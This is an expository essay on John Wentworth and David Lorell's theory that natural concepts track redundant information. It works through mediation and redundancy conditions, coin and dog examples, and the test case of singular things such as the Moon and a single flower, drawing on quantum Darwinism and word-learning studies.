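# Unique objects, one-off events and rare kinds as tests of the idea that concepts track redundant information

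## The redundancy criterion and why things without copies test it

Under the proposed redundancy criterion, a good, or natural, concept captures information that someone could recover from many separate parts of the world. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment theory, have done most to develop it. Their wider aim is to explain why minds that learn separately, such as two people or a person and a neural network, so often end up with the same concepts.

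Wentworth introduced the idea in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* with the example of pencils, which usually have a graphite core inside a wooden casing. Because this information is repeated across a great many pencils, people can learn it from whichever pencil is nearest and use it to predict the insides of others without cutting them open.

There is only one Moon, though, so nobody can learn about it from a second copy or apply what they know about it to another one. The same is true of the French Revolution and of one's grandmother. People often use singular concepts, meaning concepts of one particular thing or event, and rarely misunderstand each other when they do. If good concepts need redundancy, then either the redundancy behind "the Moon" comes from something other than multiple Moons, or the criterion covers only some of the concepts that people share.

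### Entropy, mutual information and latents

The theory uses a few quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $P(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. When it is zero, $X$ settles $Y$ completely. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it comes out the same in both directions:

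$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper. The coin and the slip share 1 bit of information if the writer never makes a mistake, but only about 0.53 bits if the writer gets it wrong one time in ten.

A latent is a variable that a modeller uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The bias of a loaded die is a latent. People see only the rolls, but the bias explains why sixes keep turning up.

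### Mediation and redundancy

Split the observations into chunks $X_1,\dots,X_n$, which might be pencils, patches of metal or batches of die rolls. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. Mediation means that the chunks are independent of one another for anyone who knows the latent:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda).$$

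Someone who knows exactly how a die is loaded gains nothing from the earlier rolls when predicting the later ones. In most real cases this holds only roughly, so the theory allows an error $\varepsilon$:

$$D_{KL}\Big(P(\Lambda,X)\,\Big\|\,P(\Lambda)\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)\Big)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. With two chunks, the condition reduces to $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon$, so the chunks share at most $\varepsilon$ bits of information given $\Lambda$.

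Redundancy comes in two strengths. Under strong redundancy one can recover the latent from any single chunk:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Under weak redundancy one can recover it while ignoring any one chunk. Writing $X_{-i}$ for all the chunks except $X_i$,

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_{-i})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i.$$

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy, at least approximately, is a natural latent. Mediation rules out latents that omit something the chunks have in common, and redundancy rules out latents that include details specific to one chunk. Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk gives the same temperature reading, and once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one corner provides no further information about their motion in another.

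Strong redundancy over atoms is too strict for everyday objects, since a single atom of a dog gives no hint that it belongs to a dog. One could also remove far more than one atom and still recognise the animal, so weak redundancy is too weak a requirement. A compromise requiring that most random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms be enough fails as it stands, because one can scramble information across a set of very large variables so that any 2 per cent of them recover it and any smaller sample reveals nothing. Wentworth and Lorell usually avoid this problem by choosing big chunks and requiring strong redundancy over those.

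The formulas also show precisely why one-off things are a problem. When $n=1$, mediation holds automatically, because there is no other chunk for the single chunk to depend on. Strong redundancy then admits anything one can compute from the chunk, including every scratch and speck of dust. Weak redundancy admits only what one can recover from no observations, which is a constant. So neither version picks out some features of a single chunk as more natural than others. The theory starts to do this at $n=2$, where strong and weak redundancy coincide because ignoring one of two chunks leaves one.

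### Why natural latents translate

Two people can make identical predictions using quite different internal models. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous for scientific theories. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when the latent variables in one person's model carry over into the other's.

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two chunks, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the chunks with a latent that satisfies mediation, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

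The exact version has a short proof. Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always agree. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so Alice's two answers are independent too. But two independent quantities that always agree can't vary. If each could be red or green, one would sometimes be red while the other was green. The value of Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's.

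For the "only if" half, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent. Once $X_1$ is known, nothing about it remains uncertain, so the chunks are trivially independent. If Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob may choose, she must be able to compute it from $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so she must be able to compute it from $X_2$ too, which is strong redundancy.

When the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most $\varepsilon_{med}+2\varepsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where $\varepsilon_{med}$ is the mediation error of Bob's latent and $\varepsilon_{red}$ is the redundancy error of Alice's. It also follows that any two natural latents over the same chunks determine each other, so they hold the same information, even if it is labelled differently. These results assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the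 world into chunks.

### Coins and dogs

A coin of unknown bias shows how much depends on the choice of chunks. If the coin is flipped three times, each flip is a chunk, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, there is no natural latent. The bias satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because a single flip gives very little information about it. Strong redundancy requires that the latent can be read off the first flip, which has only two outcomes, so the latent must be either equivalent to the first flip or a constant. The first flip fails because it matches the second only two times in three. A constant can be recovered from any flip, but it fails mediation because it leaves the flips correlated.

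In the approximate version, an $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only relative to the amount of information that the chunks share. The dependence among the three flips is only about 0.2 bits, so a constant satisfies mediation to within 0.2 bits while explaining none of that dependence.

With 1,000 flips of the coin, the first 500 and the last 500 can serve as the two chunks. For a roughly fair coin, each half estimates the bias with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/500}\approx 0.022$, so the two estimates nearly agree. The halves share about 3.4 bits, all of which the bias accounts for, so the bias is approximately natural. It isn't exactly natural because the second half still adds roughly half a bit to what the first half reveals about the bias, narrowing the standard error to about 0.016. Each flip could instead be its own chunk under weak redundancy, since any 999 of the flips give nearly the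 same estimate. However, the proven error bounds grow with the number of chunks, so two large chunks give much better bounds than a thousand small ones.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a related case. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin's bias is very close to a half, both batches give the same median. The uncertainty about one batch's median given the other batch averages 0.058 bits. The bias mediates between the batches exactly, so by the theorem it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median is redundant but not natural, because the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information and the median carries at most one of them.

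No finite run of flips settles every decimal place of a bias, so the strict condition $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$ can hold only for a rounded version of the bias. A looser "stochastic" form of redundancy requires only that the other chunks add almost nothing about the latent once one chunk is known, $I(\Lambda;X_j\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$. In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that wherever a latent meets the looser condition, some latent also meets the strict one. That proof contained a faulty step, and a computer-checked proof for two chunks replaced it in 2026. Moving from the looser condition to the strict one can multiply the total error by a constant. The proven value of that constant has fallen from 1,771 to 96, and numerical searches suggest the true value is near 2.

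Dogs need the same treatment as coin flips. A single dog is a poor guide to dogs in general, because the one in front of you may have three legs. So the chunks have to be large groups, say 1,000 or 10,000 dogs picked at random with no sorting by breed. Each group gives nearly the same statistics for legs, weights and genes, and for someone who knows those general facts, one group reveals almost nothing more about another. The natural latent over dogs is that body of general facts. (Whether this particular animal is a dog is a separate latent, which one can read off its face, its bark or its genome.)

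On this account, people apparently organise their thinking around a latent whose value they mostly don't know, since the consensus dog genome alone runs to about 1.2 gigabytes. Why such a latent should be useful to them is an open question. Mediation also requires the latent to contain more than most people mean by "dog". Poodles resemble poodles more than they resemble other dogs, so a latent that removes every dependence between dogs has to include the facts about each breed. The construction depends on there being thousands of dogs, and a kind with three known members can't supply two groups of a thousand.

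### Words from one to five examples

Much of the case for the criterion rests on how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible images. The rule for whether a picture shows a dog is one of $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible yes-or-no rules. Finding it by brute force would take roughly $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled pictures, whereas people usually need between one and five.

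In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explained this ability by proposing that learners combine what they already know about plausible meanings with the statistical structure of the examples. They tested the model in three experiments on adults and children. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* cites several behavioural studies in which children as young as three still knew a word weeks or months after meeting it once, along with a few with contrary results.

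If a handful of examples is enough to learn a word, the child must do nearly all the learning before anyone says it. The child has already noticed a fairly small set of things the word could refer to, and only has to work out which one it is. The parent must have noticed the same candidates, despite having met different dogs. Both would find the information that can be recovered from any decent sample of dogs, which is redundant because each sample contains it.

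The link is weaker than the enormous numbers suggest. Any finite learner rules out almost every rule before it sees any pictures. A neural network with a trillion 64-bit parameters, for example, can represent at most $2^{64\text{ trillion}}$ rules, a tiny fraction of the total. So the numbers show that something rules out nearly all the rules, but assumptions built into human brains could account for a good part of that. A child learning "dog" also already has concepts of heads, legs and animals, and so has little left to learn.

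The argument from fast word learning bears on singular concepts because it applies to names as well as to kinds. *A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants* reports experiments in which infants saw a series of similar objects. Twelve-month-olds recognised the last three objects they had seen when each had its own name, but failed to recognise even the most recent when all the objects shared one name. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in this online study, though it was in the same direction as earlier laboratory results, and a second experiment found a link between naming and memory at seven months. So within their first year, infants seem able to treat a word as the name of one individual. If fast word learning is evidence that people have a stock of redundant candidates for words to attach to, that stock must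 include individuals as well as kinds.

### Where the copies can come from

The formulas don't require the chunks to be members of a kind. $X_1$ and $X_2$ can be any two pieces of the world, so there may still be copies of the information about a thing that has no duplicates.

| Source of copies | Example of chunks | What one can recover from any chunk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instances | large random groups of dogs | general facts about dogs |
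| Parts | small patches of metal on a spinning gear | how fast the gear is turning |
| Moments | the state of one system at widely separated times | whatever the system conserves |
| Records and observers | a tossed coin and a written note of the result | how the coin fell |

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses the example of a gear. A patch of its surface only nanometres wide contains a hundred or so atoms, and averaging their motion about the axle gives a good estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. Given that speed, the atoms' remaining motion in one patch is independent of that in a distant patch. So even with only one gear, the speed is a natural latent over patches that are far enough apart.

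Wentworth and Lorell use a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one, to treat redundancy across moments in time. Suppose that over a long period one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest is thoroughly mixed. The early and late states then share that component and are otherwise nearly independent, so the component is a natural latent across time.

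With records, the quality of the copying matters a good deal. Someone could erase the result of the coin toss and restore it from the note, then erase the note and restore it from the coin, over and over. If the note is perfect, the result survives any number of rounds. If the note is wrong one time in ten, each full round has about a 20 per cent chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost nothing of it survives. Many observers together can make up for individual errors. If many people measure the same stick independently, each with a typical error of $\sigma$, the average of $n$ measurements is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and dropping any one measurement barely changes it.

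These sources aren't interchangeable. The patches of a gear give that gear's speed but no information about gears in general. Gas in a working piston has the same temperature throughout at any instant, so measuring any part of it is enough. But the temperature may be different a minute later, and then the earlier measurement doesn't give the new temperature. The stick's length is redundant across the notebooks of the people who measured it, but burning the notebooks wouldn't change the length. So when someone defends a singular concept by pointing to copies, one has to check which copies they mean and whether the information in them is what the concept is about.

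### The claim under test

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner broke the theory into separate claims. Singular concepts test the claim that every natural concept is a function of redundant information, where a natural concept is roughly one that a wide range of minds would learn. They point out that the theory does not include the converse, so a redundant quantity that no one has a concept of is no objection to it. For example, a gear's speed and temperature are both redundant across its patches, so three times the speed plus five times the temperature is redundant too, but nobody has any use for that quantity.

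The claim that concepts track redundant information would be empty if nearly all information were redundant. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore list a companion claim, that most information in our universe is not redundant. For example, nobody can work out the velocity of one atom in a gear from a patch on the far side. This matters for singular things because copies are easy to make. Two photographs of a grain of sand are enough to make its shape redundant. A defence of "the Moon" that works equally well for any grain of sand doesn't explain why people have a concept of the Moon but not of the grain.

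A counterexample would be evidence against this claim but not against the translation theorem. The theorem concerns only what Alice can guarantee whatever Bob is like, so it allows two people to share a concept that isn't based on redundant information, for example because they have similar brains or had the same teacher. A problem with one formula for redundancy would also be less serious than a problem with the general idea. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in the formal definitions of redundancy than in most of his other claims.

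The clearest counterexample would be a concept that many minds form and share even though its content depends on information found in only one chunk of the world, so that nobody could form it if that chunk were destroyed. A private concept wouldn't count, because the theory doesn't cover concepts that only one mind would form. The theory could also fail less dramatically if there were many copies of the information but they didn't contain enough to determine the concept. For example, rocks, photographs and old astronomical tables might be enough to recover the Moon's size, shape, colour and orbit, but not to distinguish the Moon from an exact duplicate.

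## The Moon: one object with many parts, moments and observers

Wentworth and Lorell have analysed a wooden chair, which is the closest of their examples to the Moon. They argue that two natural latents make a chair a single object. One is its position and orientation, which all its parts share at any one time. The other is its geometry, the shape and arrangement of the parts, which stays the same over time. If either latent stops being natural, for example because someone saws the chair into pieces, treating the chair as one object becomes less useful.

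### Parts and moments

For the Moon at a single moment, the chunks can be well-separated blocks of lunar rock a kilometre across. Three numbers give the position of the Moon's centre and three more give its orientation. Someone with a map of the Moon can work out all six from the position and orientation of one block. So strong redundancy holds, although the precision depends on the size of the block. If surveyors locate both ends of a one-kilometre block to within a millimetre, they know its orientation to about a millionth of a radian. Over the Moon's radius of 1,737 km, that error grows to nearly two metres. The map is essential because a block of unknown origin could belong anywhere on the Moon, so position and orientation are redundant only for someone who already knows the Moon's shape.

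Mediation requires the blocks' remaining movements to be independent once the Moon's position and orientation are known. Moonquakes shake neighbouring blocks together, so the blocks have to be far apart. Tides make even blocks on opposite sides move in step, because the Earth's gravity flexes the solid Moon by roughly ten centimetres over a month. Anyone working to the nearest metre can ignore this flexing, but anyone working in centimetres has to add it to the latent or treat it as known background. Wentworth and Lorell treat sound and heat in the chair as known background.

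For the shape, the chunks are the states of the whole Moon on different dates. Redundancy is easy to satisfy here: a survey in January and a survey in June would find the same mountains and, apart from a few small new ones, the same craters. (Objects that change their shape and replace their matter, such as a flower, need a different latent.)

Mediation fails for the Moon, however, because its states on different dates are not independent given its shape. Anyone who knows where the Moon is in January and how fast it is moving can predict where it will be in June. In a busy house, by contrast, a chair's position in January is little help in finding it in June, so the chair's states on the two dates are roughly independent given its shape.

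The Moon's shape falls far short of mediation, which requires the January and June states to share almost no information once the shape is known. We can divide the orbit into 720 steps of half a degree, each about as wide as the Moon looks in the sky. For someone who knows the shape but nothing about where the Moon is in its orbit, its position has $\log_2 720\approx 9.5$ bits of uncertainty. The January state removes nearly all of that uncertainty about June, so the two states share at least 9 bits given the shape. Finer steps give a higher number.

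### Adding the orbit to the latent

Including the facts that determine the orbit solves this problem. If the Earth and Moon were alone in space, five numbers would give the size, shape and orientation of the Moon's elliptical path, and a sixth would give the Moon's place on it on some reference date. The Sun's gravity slowly turns the ellipse and the plane it lies in, but the Moon's position and velocity on one date, together with the same facts about the other bodies that pull on it, are enough to calculate its position and velocity on other dates. The Moon's rotation adds little information because the Moon turns once per orbit, keeping nearly the same face towards the Earth.

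Under Wentworth and Lorell's test, two chunks have an exact natural latent if and only if some quantity computed from the first always equals some quantity computed from the second, and the chunks are independent given its value. For the Moon, the chunks can be its states in January and June. Newton's laws let us calculate its position and velocity on a reference date from either state, and the two answers agree, so this is the shared quantity. Given this quantity and the Moon's shape, what remains in each state is mostly the jostling of atoms, and the jostling in January doesn't help predict the jostling in June.

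The argument depends on the scrambling of the atoms. If physics were deterministic and an observer could measure and compute everything, the Moon's state in January would fix its state in June down to the last atom, and the natural latent between the two dates would be the Moon's complete state. Shape and orbit stand out only because real observers can still predict them long after the details have become unpredictable.

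Philipp Strasberg, a physicist, uses the Moon to make a closely related point. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, notes that many parts of the universe record the Moon's position at each time, but that these positions are far from independent, because its initial conditions predict them all. In symbols, if $X_1,\dots,X_L$ are its positions at $L$ different times,

$$H(X_1,\dots,X_L)\ll\sum_{i=1}^{L}H(X_i).$$

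When the Moon's positions on 100 dates are rounded to half-degree steps, as before, their individual entropies add up to 950 bits. But for someone who knows the path and period, a single starting point fixes all 100 positions. The rounded positions can distinguish at most 72,000 starting points, so their joint entropy is at most about 16 bits.

With the orbit included, the analysis explains well why it is useful to treat the Moon as one lasting object. It works equally well for a bolt that an astronaut has dropped in orbit. The bolt's parts share a position and orientation, it keeps its shape, and its path is predictable for a while. Yet almost everyone has a concept of the Moon, and almost nobody has one of the bolt. An obvious difference is that billions of people can see the Moon.

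### A hundred observers

Suppose a hundred people standing in a field measure the Moon's apparent width at the same moment. Each is typically wrong by 3 arcminutes, or a twentieth of a degree, which is about a tenth of the Moon's width. As with the stick that many people measure, independent errors partly cancel, and the average of the readings has an error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{100}}=0.3\text{ arcminutes}.$$

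Leaving out any one person typically changes the average by only 0.03 arcminutes, so the width is weakly redundant across the readings.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* tests how well such readings preserve a value by erasing and restoring them, as with the coin and the note. For the Moon, forget the true width, and draw a new one at random from the values that the hundred readings make plausible. It will typically be 0.3 arcminutes from their average. Then forget the readings and draw a hundred new ones around the new width. Their average will typically be another 0.3 arcminutes away. The two steps are independent, so a full round moves the average by about $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.42$ arcminutes, and since the moves go in random directions they partly cancel. After $t$ rounds the typical drift is

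$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}\approx 0.42\sqrt t\text{ arcminutes}.$$

After ten rounds, the average has drifted by about 1.3 arcminutes. The drift reaches 3 arcminutes, the error of a single reading, after 50 rounds, or $n/2$. With a million observers, that would take 500,000 rounds. The original value eventually disappears if the number of observers is fixed, but enough observers can preserve it through any fixed number of rounds. Whether the width counts as conserved therefore depends on which number grows first. In practice both numbers are finite, and the width is redundant to a degree.

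The observers have to be in one field because the Moon's apparent width depends on where the observer is. Someone who sees it overhead is almost one Earth radius closer to it than someone who sees it on the horizon, so it looks about half an arcminute wider to them. That difference is larger than the error of the average.

Shared errors are a more serious problem than distance. Bright discs tend to look too large against a dark sky. If this adds 2 arcminutes to everyone's reading, the average will be 2 arcminutes too wide no matter how many people take part. The readings still agree, so the natural latent over them is the true width plus the shared error. Some of what is redundant across human observers may therefore be a fact about human eyes. Comparing the readings with a different sort of chunk, such as a photograph from a well-calibrated camera, would expose the shared error.

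The apparent width is also a latent for that moment only, because it varies between roughly 29 and 34 arcminutes over a month as the Moon's distance changes. Readings from different nights have the Moon's actual diameter, 3,474 km, in common, but calculating it from an apparent width requires the distance on that night, so we need the facts about the orbit here too.

### Copies in scattered light

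The hundred observers can agree only because each of them catches different light from the same object. The physicist Wojciech Zurek developed quantum Darwinism to explain how that is possible in a world that obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. When light or air interacts with the object, the superposition breaks down, a process called decoherence. The interaction leaves many copies of the information about the object's position in its surroundings, and observers read these copies without touching the object. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, points out that people get the vast majority of their data from photons, and that their eyes usually catch a very small fraction of those available.

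Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, worked out how many copies there are in a simple case. A small sphere of insulating material is in an equal superposition of two nearby places, so specifying its location takes 1 bit. Light shines on it from one direction, with the mixture of wavelengths that a hot body gives off. They calculated how much someone could learn about the location from a given fraction of the photons.

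Soon after the light arrives, a small fraction gives almost the whole bit, and further photons only confirm it. If $f_\delta$ is the smallest fraction that gives all but a share $\delta$ of the information, the number of copies is $R_\delta=1/f_\delta$. For example, if a thousandth of the photons is enough, there are a thousand copies. After the superposition has broken down, the number grows in proportion to time:

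$$R_\delta\approx\frac{1}{\ln\!\big(1/(2\delta\ln 2)\big)}\cdot\frac{t}{\tau_D}.$$

Here $\tau_D$ is the decoherence time, which sets how fast the light destroys the superposition. For $\delta=0.1$ the first factor is about a half, so a new copy appears about every two decoherence times. Decoherence times are extremely short even for tiny objects. Riedel and Zurek estimate that one microsecond of sunlight leaves about 100 million copies of the location of a dust grain one micrometre across. This figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because their formula assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and the grain is larger than visible wavelengths, which are around half a micrometre.

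The number of copies depends on the direction of the light. Light that came perfectly evenly from all sides would produce no copies, although decoherence would still happen. The information goes into the directions of the photons, and when every direction is already equally full, scattering some photons from one direction to another leaves no readable trace. Real light is never that even, so the effect on the number of copies should be modest. The Moon is close to the opposite extreme, because the Sun lights it from one side against a dark sky.

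One strict definition in this field, which Strasberg reviews alongside two others, requires the fragments of the environment to be independent given the state of the object, and each fragment to distinguish the possible states perfectly. These requirements are quantum forms of mediation and strong redundancy, the conditions for a natural latent. As with coin flips, the choice of chunks matters. In Riedel and Zurek's model, a single photon doesn't carry enough information to distinguish the two locations, so each chunk has to be a large bundle of photons.

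Riedel, whose own work tries to define the branches of a quantum state by looking for variables that many separate regions of space record, suggested that Wentworth's theory and quantum Darwinism have run into some of the same problems. One is how to divide up the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. The particles' positions share information, but this redundancy disappears if one describes the same situation by their midpoint and the distance between them. Riedel's answer for physics is to divide the world into regions of space, since interactions are local. That suits the Moon well, because blocks of rock and the light in different places already occupy separate regions.

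He also thought Wentworth had neglected a property that physicists value in quantities such as pressure. A few such quantities together predict their own future values without the microscopic details. The Moon's position and velocity do this nearly perfectly, and that may explain more about why people keep track of the Moon than the number of copies does. The two properties are different, because the drift in a hundred observers' readings depends on how many readings there are, while the predictability of an orbit doesn't.

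### Laboratory tests

Experiments have reproduced the copying on a small scale. In *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) used qubits, the two-state quantum systems used to build quantum computers. In one test, two qubits represented the object and ten represented the photons, each making an imperfect record with randomly chosen settings. As the number of photon qubits rose from two to six to ten, the object's state clustered more sharply around two definite alternatives.

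A second test used one qubit as the object, four as its environment and four more to disturb the environment. Without the disturbance, reading one environment qubit gave essentially the full bit about the object. Reading more added nothing until the researchers included all four, which raised the total to 1.83 bits, against an ideal of 2. The extra information comes from quantum correlations that show up only in the environment as a whole, so an ordinary observer, who sees only a small part of it, never detects them.

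Doucet and Deffner (2026), in *From compatibility of measurements to exploring Quantum Darwinism on NISQ*, ran a smaller system, with one object qubit and two environment qubits, on machines built by IBM and IonQ. Their model has a setting that spoils the copying. When they simulated 5,000 random choices of measurement and starting state with the copying spoiled, practically all of them showed non-classical behaviour. None did in similar simulations with the copying intact.

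These experiments confirm that the right kind of copying produces the predicted pattern. They can't show how common such copying is in nature, because the researchers built it into the circuits. Strasberg argues that very few natural systems follow the idealised pattern exactly. Physicists also haven't agreed on how to count the copies. Mutual information between quantum systems includes leftover quantum correlations as well as records, so *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* (2025) proposes a measure that counts only fragments with accessible classical information.

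### Copies that nobody can read

If a microsecond of sunlight leaves 100 million copies of the information about a dust grain's position, a shortage of copies can't explain why nobody has a concept of that particular grain. Counting copies in light distinguishes the Moon from the grain no better than the rigid-body analysis distinguishes the Moon from the bolt.

Strasberg suggests that agreement between observers requires not only redundancy but also copies that those observers can read. For objects much smaller than the wavelength of light, the copies are in the phase of the photons, meaning the timing of the light wave's peaks and troughs. Human eyes can't detect such tiny differences in phase.

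Ordinary optics applies to objects much larger than the wavelength. Light from a dark plain on the Moon reaches the eye from a different direction than light from the bright highlands beside it, and eyes can easily detect differences in direction, brightness and colour. A full Moon sends tens of billions of photons a second into a dark-adapted eye. The light also preserves the order of successive moments. Light reaching the Earth shows where the Moon was 1.3 seconds ago, and light farther out shows where it was earlier.

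Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's definition of redundancy, Strasberg's doesn't require the records to be independent of one another given the event. A hundred observers with the same glare in their eyes could therefore still have redundant records of the Moon's width in Strasberg's sense. Under mediation, which does require this kind of independence, the latent would have to include the glare.

### How far the copies reach

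Far enough from an object, no readable copies of the information about it remain. Chan, Lang and Jenner raise this as an objection to the mathematics behind the redundancy criterion. The speed of a gear is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy, and will also have erased it by the time the universe runs down. They argue that most useful concepts work over limited distances and times, whereas the theorems often describe an infinite limit.

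Wentworth's telephone theorem is their main example. Under the theorem, information passing through a long series of layers is, in the long run, either perfectly conserved or completely lost. At any finite distance it may be partly conserved, and the theorem doesn't determine how much. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) is harsher, and argues that the theorem's conclusion about the infinite case isn't the limit of any sensible result about finite cases.

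Wentworth agreed with the objection about finite distances and said that he was already working on it. The theorem about Alice and Bob in *Natural Latents* largely avoids the difficulty, because it applies to any two chunks, near or far, and states its errors explicitly. But it leaves open which chunks to use, and for the Moon the answer changes with distance. A sharp human eye can make out details about one arcminute across, which gives these rough limits:

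| What someone sees | Size | Distance at which the unaided eye loses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An astronaut's boot print | 30 cm | 1 km |
| Mare Crisium, a dark plain | about 500 km | 1.7 million km |
| The Moon as a disc | 3,474 km | 12 million km |
| The Moon as a point of light | – | about 2 billion km, ignoring the Sun's glare |

Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether abstractions come in clearly separate levels or shade into one another. In the Moon's case they shade into one another. Someone 100 million km away could follow the Moon as a moving dot and work out its orbit, but would know nothing about its plains. If that person talked to someone on Earth, the theorem would guarantee translation for the orbit, which is redundant across both places, but not for the plains.

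The Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, is a more extreme case. A square metre there receives roughly one photon of reflected light from the Moon every 50,000 years, and about 250 billion from the Sun in the same time. Most of the Moon's light still arrives, but it is spread very thin. In principle, a perfect telescope about 3.4 million km across could make out the Moon's disc from Andromeda, collecting several million of its photons each second. A neighbouring telescope of the same size would collect a separate copy of the same information. The Moon's shape is therefore redundant even at that distance, over large enough chunks, and whether noise has washed it out depends on how much light an observer can gather.

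Strong and weak redundancy give different results when some chunks are far from the object. Suppose the chunks are two observatories on Earth and a square metre of Andromeda. Strong redundancy fails for the Moon's shape, because one can learn nothing about it from the square metre. Weak redundancy holds, because at least one observatory is left whichever chunk one ignores, and it still holds if more uninformative regions are added. Under weak redundancy, the Moon's shape can therefore be natural across the whole universe even though all the usable copies are near the Earth. Unfortunately, so can the shape of a grain of sand that someone has photographed twice. To exclude the grain, one has to require copies in most of some region, and a concept is then natural relative to that region.

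Many general concepts are in the same position, so this is less damaging to singular concepts than it may seem. As far as anyone knows, every dog is on or near the Earth, so a square metre of Andromeda is as uninformative about dogs as it is about the Moon. The theory also doesn't require every mind to have every natural concept already. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's example, a person who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it quickly after seeing some. An astronomer from Andromeda who came to the Earth would presumably learn the concept "the Moon" within a few nights. The astronomer wouldn't need to travel to learn concepts such as temperature, which have instances everywhere.

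Making the concept relative to a region also helps with the dust grain. People can read copies of the grain's position only within arm's length, if they can see it at all. Copies of the Moon's position are readable across about half the Earth at any moment and nearly all of it within a day or so, clouds permitting. This difference gives people who have never met a reason to share a concept of the Moon but not of the grain. But the reason depends on people's size, location and eyesight as well as on the Moon. For a microscopic creature with phase-sensitive detectors and a lifespan of a few seconds, the grain might be the more natural concept.

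## One flower that grows and replaces its molecules

A flower is harder to follow than the Moon because it changes shape and replaces its matter. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth (2020) turned this difficulty into a programming task. A simulation models every molecule in a garden. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then keep track of that flower. At any later time, it should be able to draw a box around the flower, produce a picture of it without the background, and list the molecules inside it.

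Meanwhile the flower may move, bloom and wilt. It regularly replaces most of its molecules, and other flowers may look just like it. The program may return an error once the flower has rotted away, but until then it should pick out roughly what a person means by "this flower".

### Definitions that lose the flower

Wentworth rejects six simple definitions, each because of a case in which a person would still know which flower was meant.

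| Proposed definition of the flower | Case in which it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | The flower replaces its molecules |
| Whatever is in the place where the flower started | The flower moves |
| Whatever looks as the flower did at the start | The flower blooms, or a similar one grows nearby |
| An instance of a recurring pattern, found by clustering | There are no other flowers |
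| The dense region connected through space and time to the original one | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
| Cells with the original DNA, plus anything within a few microns of them | Someone swells the flower for expansion microscopy, which bursts its cells |

A clustering algorithm sorts observations into groups that resemble one another, which is a natural way to discover a kind such as "flower". If the garden has only one flower, there is no group to discover, yet people can recognise and follow an object unlike anything they have seen before. Clustering also falls short when there are many flowers, because knowing that something is a flower doesn't tell the program whether it is the one the user marked.

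### The boundary criterion

Wentworth's own proposal builds on an earlier definition of abstraction. It divides the variables of the simulation into those inside a boundary, $X$, those far away, $Y$, and those in between, $Z$. Noise in $Z$ wipes out most of the information about $X$ before it reaches $Y$. What gets through is a summary, $f(X)$, which is all that anyone needs from $X$ to predict $Y$:

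$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid f(X)).$$

For a flower, the summary includes the outer shape and colour, which affect air currents, raindrops, insects and the light that reaches people's eyes. It contains what someone could learn about the flower without cutting it open or using a microscope, so it mostly leaves out the arrangement of the cells. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* later argued that this definition is equivalent to the redundancy criterion.

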